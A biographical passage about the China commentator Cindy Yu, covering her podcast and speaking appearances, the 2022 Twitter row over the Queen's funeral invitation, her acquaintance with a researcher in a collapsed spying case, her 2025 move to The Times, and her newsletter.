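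Besides appearing on the Oxford alumni podcast in June 2021, Yu was a guest on Talking Politics, a well-known politics podcast presented by the Cambridge academics David Runciman and Helen Thompson. In the episode, London Review of Books' *Where is China heading*, they asked her about Beijing's plans for Hong Kong and Taiwan, whether Xi Jinping was really a socialist, and why he had not gone to Glasgow for the United Nations climate summit. The summit was in November 2021, so the episode must date from about then. Chinese Whispers was little more than a year old, but the presenters were already treating Yu as an expert.

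Yu began speaking at public events before she had a China podcast. She spoke at the Battle of Ideas in 2019 and recorded an episode of Chinese Whispers there five years later. In 2025 the Cliveden festival listed her as a speaker. Her role at the Institute of Art and Ideas is less clear, because its page about her does not connect her to any particular debate.

She also does corporate work. *Cindy Yu keynote speaker*, a page from the speakers' agency Riva Media, offers her as a host, moderator and after-dinner speaker. According to the page, she has presented at Sibos, a large annual banking conference, and at the Greater China Conference of the Swiss bank UBS. She has also given keynote speeches to industry groups in Britain, Denmark and Italy. The agency has an interest in making its speakers sound busy, but these claims are fairly specific.

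### The Queen's funeral and a newspaper photograph

Yu knew that some readers would be suspicious of a China commentator who came from China. In *I'd be the perfect communist shill* (27 August 2022), she listed facts about herself that might make her look like a shill, starting with her birth and upbringing in China. Within a month, she had her first big row on Twitter.

The row was about whether Chinese representatives should attend the funeral of Queen Elizabeth II on 19 September. Britain had not invited Russia, Syria or Myanmar, among others, and some Conservative politicians wanted it to withdraw China's invitation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Britain and the world bid farewell to Queen Elizabeth*. The Speaker of the House of Commons had reportedly refused to let a Chinese delegation visit the Queen's coffin in Parliament.

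Yu wrote an article against withdrawing the invitation. Goldkorn interviewed her on 11 October and said her argument was that it was silly to antagonise the Chinese government needlessly. She did not correct him. She said the attack was the biggest she had faced, "quite annoying" and at times difficult. She closed Twitter, switched off her phone and spent her weekend on other things. She had always expected something like it and did not think she could claim to be a victim, because she was a journalist with a public persona.

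She was more concerned about how such attacks might affect her writing, and told Goldkorn that she did not want to start censoring herself to avoid a backlash on Twitter. She also worried about censoring herself because of the Chinese government, as she had family in China and wanted to be able to travel there. But at the time she found it harder to deal with people who thought she was not anti-China enough.

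Yu said she checked her judgement with close friends who also worked on China but had different perspectives. They helped her work out whether she had been too soft or her critics were being unfair. She thought she might have blind spots because she came from a fairly privileged, well-educated family and belonged to China's Han majority.

A year later, newspapers published a photograph of Yu next to a parliamentary researcher whom police had arrested that March on suspicion of spying for China. It was taken in February 2023 at a panel in Parliament called "Defeating the dictators".

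Yu gave her own account in *How I got to know Westminster's 'Chinese agent'* (2023), in The Spectator's issue of 16 September. She and the researcher were both China watchers in their twenties who worked in Westminster. She knew him through work, and they sometimes met socially. She learned of his arrest only from news reports and wrote that she couldn't believe what she was reading. The article included his statement that he was "completely innocent" and had spent his career trying to educate others about the threats presented by the Chinese Communist Party.

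The authorities had not charged him when Yu wrote the article. In April 2024 they charged him and a second man under the Official Secrets Act, according to the Associated Press's *UK drops charges against two men accused of spying for China* (2025). Both men denied the charges. On 15 September 2025, a month before the trial was due to begin, prosecutors told the court they did not have enough evidence to continue, as Tobin and Holden reported for Reuters. The judge then entered not guilty verdicts for both men, according to City AM's *China spying case collapse leads to 'interference' accusations*. Outside the court, the researcher said he was "relieved that justice has been served".

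### The Times

By the time the case ended, Yu had left The Spectator. She apparently announced her move to The Times on X on 12 March 2025, and The Spectator told her podcast listeners 12 days later. She started in May as a columnist and contributing editor, and some of her biographies also list The Sunday Times, its sister paper. A contributing editor is usually a regular writer who does not manage staff, so Yu had gone from running a department to mainly writing.

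She seems to have visited China between the two jobs. On 16 May she published "Hello from The Times — and some photos from China" in her newsletter, which has the same name as her old podcast.

In one of her first columns for The Times, Yu denied being a Chinese spy. The column had appeared by 27 May, when she mentioned it in the title of another newsletter post. It is unclear whether a particular accusation prompted it. The column seems to have included details of her education, so she was probably also introducing herself to her new readers. She had addressed much the same suspicion in The Spectator in 2022.

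She probably wrote a column every week or two, at least at first. The Spectator had told listeners that she would write a "regular column on China", without saying how often, but the post of 27 May was an update on her "latest columns" only 11 days after the one in which she said hello.

Her newsletter gives a good idea of her subjects that summer, although some posts may not have been based on columns. On 9 June she wrote about what the West gets wrong about Chinese students, less than two weeks after the American government said it would start revoking their visas. She compared this with the mistakes America made during the Red Scare, its 20th-century campaign against suspected communists.

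On 24 June she used the craze for Labubu dolls, made by a Chinese toy company, to write about tensions between generations in China. On 7 July she wrote about a man she called Taiwan's Joe Rogan, after the American podcaster, and what he revealed about the island's divisions over China. She also covered the British government's "bottled" audit of its relations with China that day. (To bottle something is British slang for losing your nerve.) The mix of politics and popular culture was much the same as on her podcast.

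At least one article in The Times was apparently not about China. It appeared in the food and drink section and seems to have been about Yu, Lidl and Oxford.

Yu started the newsletter on 24 March 2025, the day The Spectator announced the end of her podcast, with a post titled "Chinese Whispers 2.0". She publishes it on Substack and used it to keep commenting on the news while she was between jobs. On 16 April, four days after Parliament passed an emergency law to take control of British Steel's Scunthorpe plant from its Chinese owner, she argued that the affair was unlikely to be a Chinese conspiracy but was still a problem.

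She published eight posts in the first 15 weeks, about one a fortnight, and later slowed slightly. Reletter, a newsletter directory, counted 26 posts by May 2026. It describes the newsletter as weekly, but its own figure works out at about two a month.

Yu returned to Coffee House Shots in early 2026 alongside Sam Olsen, who writes a newsletter called States of Play. They discussed how Britain could protect its security and still trade with China, after Donald Trump and several British critics of China had objected to Starmer's trip there. Both guests thought politicians should explain how such visits affected people at home. Yu also argued that politicians needed to be more consistent about China, and mentioned Cleverly, whose speech she had written about three years earlier.

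The Spectator's author page still lists Yu as a Times columnist, and she does not appear to have taken another post or started a new podcast since joining the paper.
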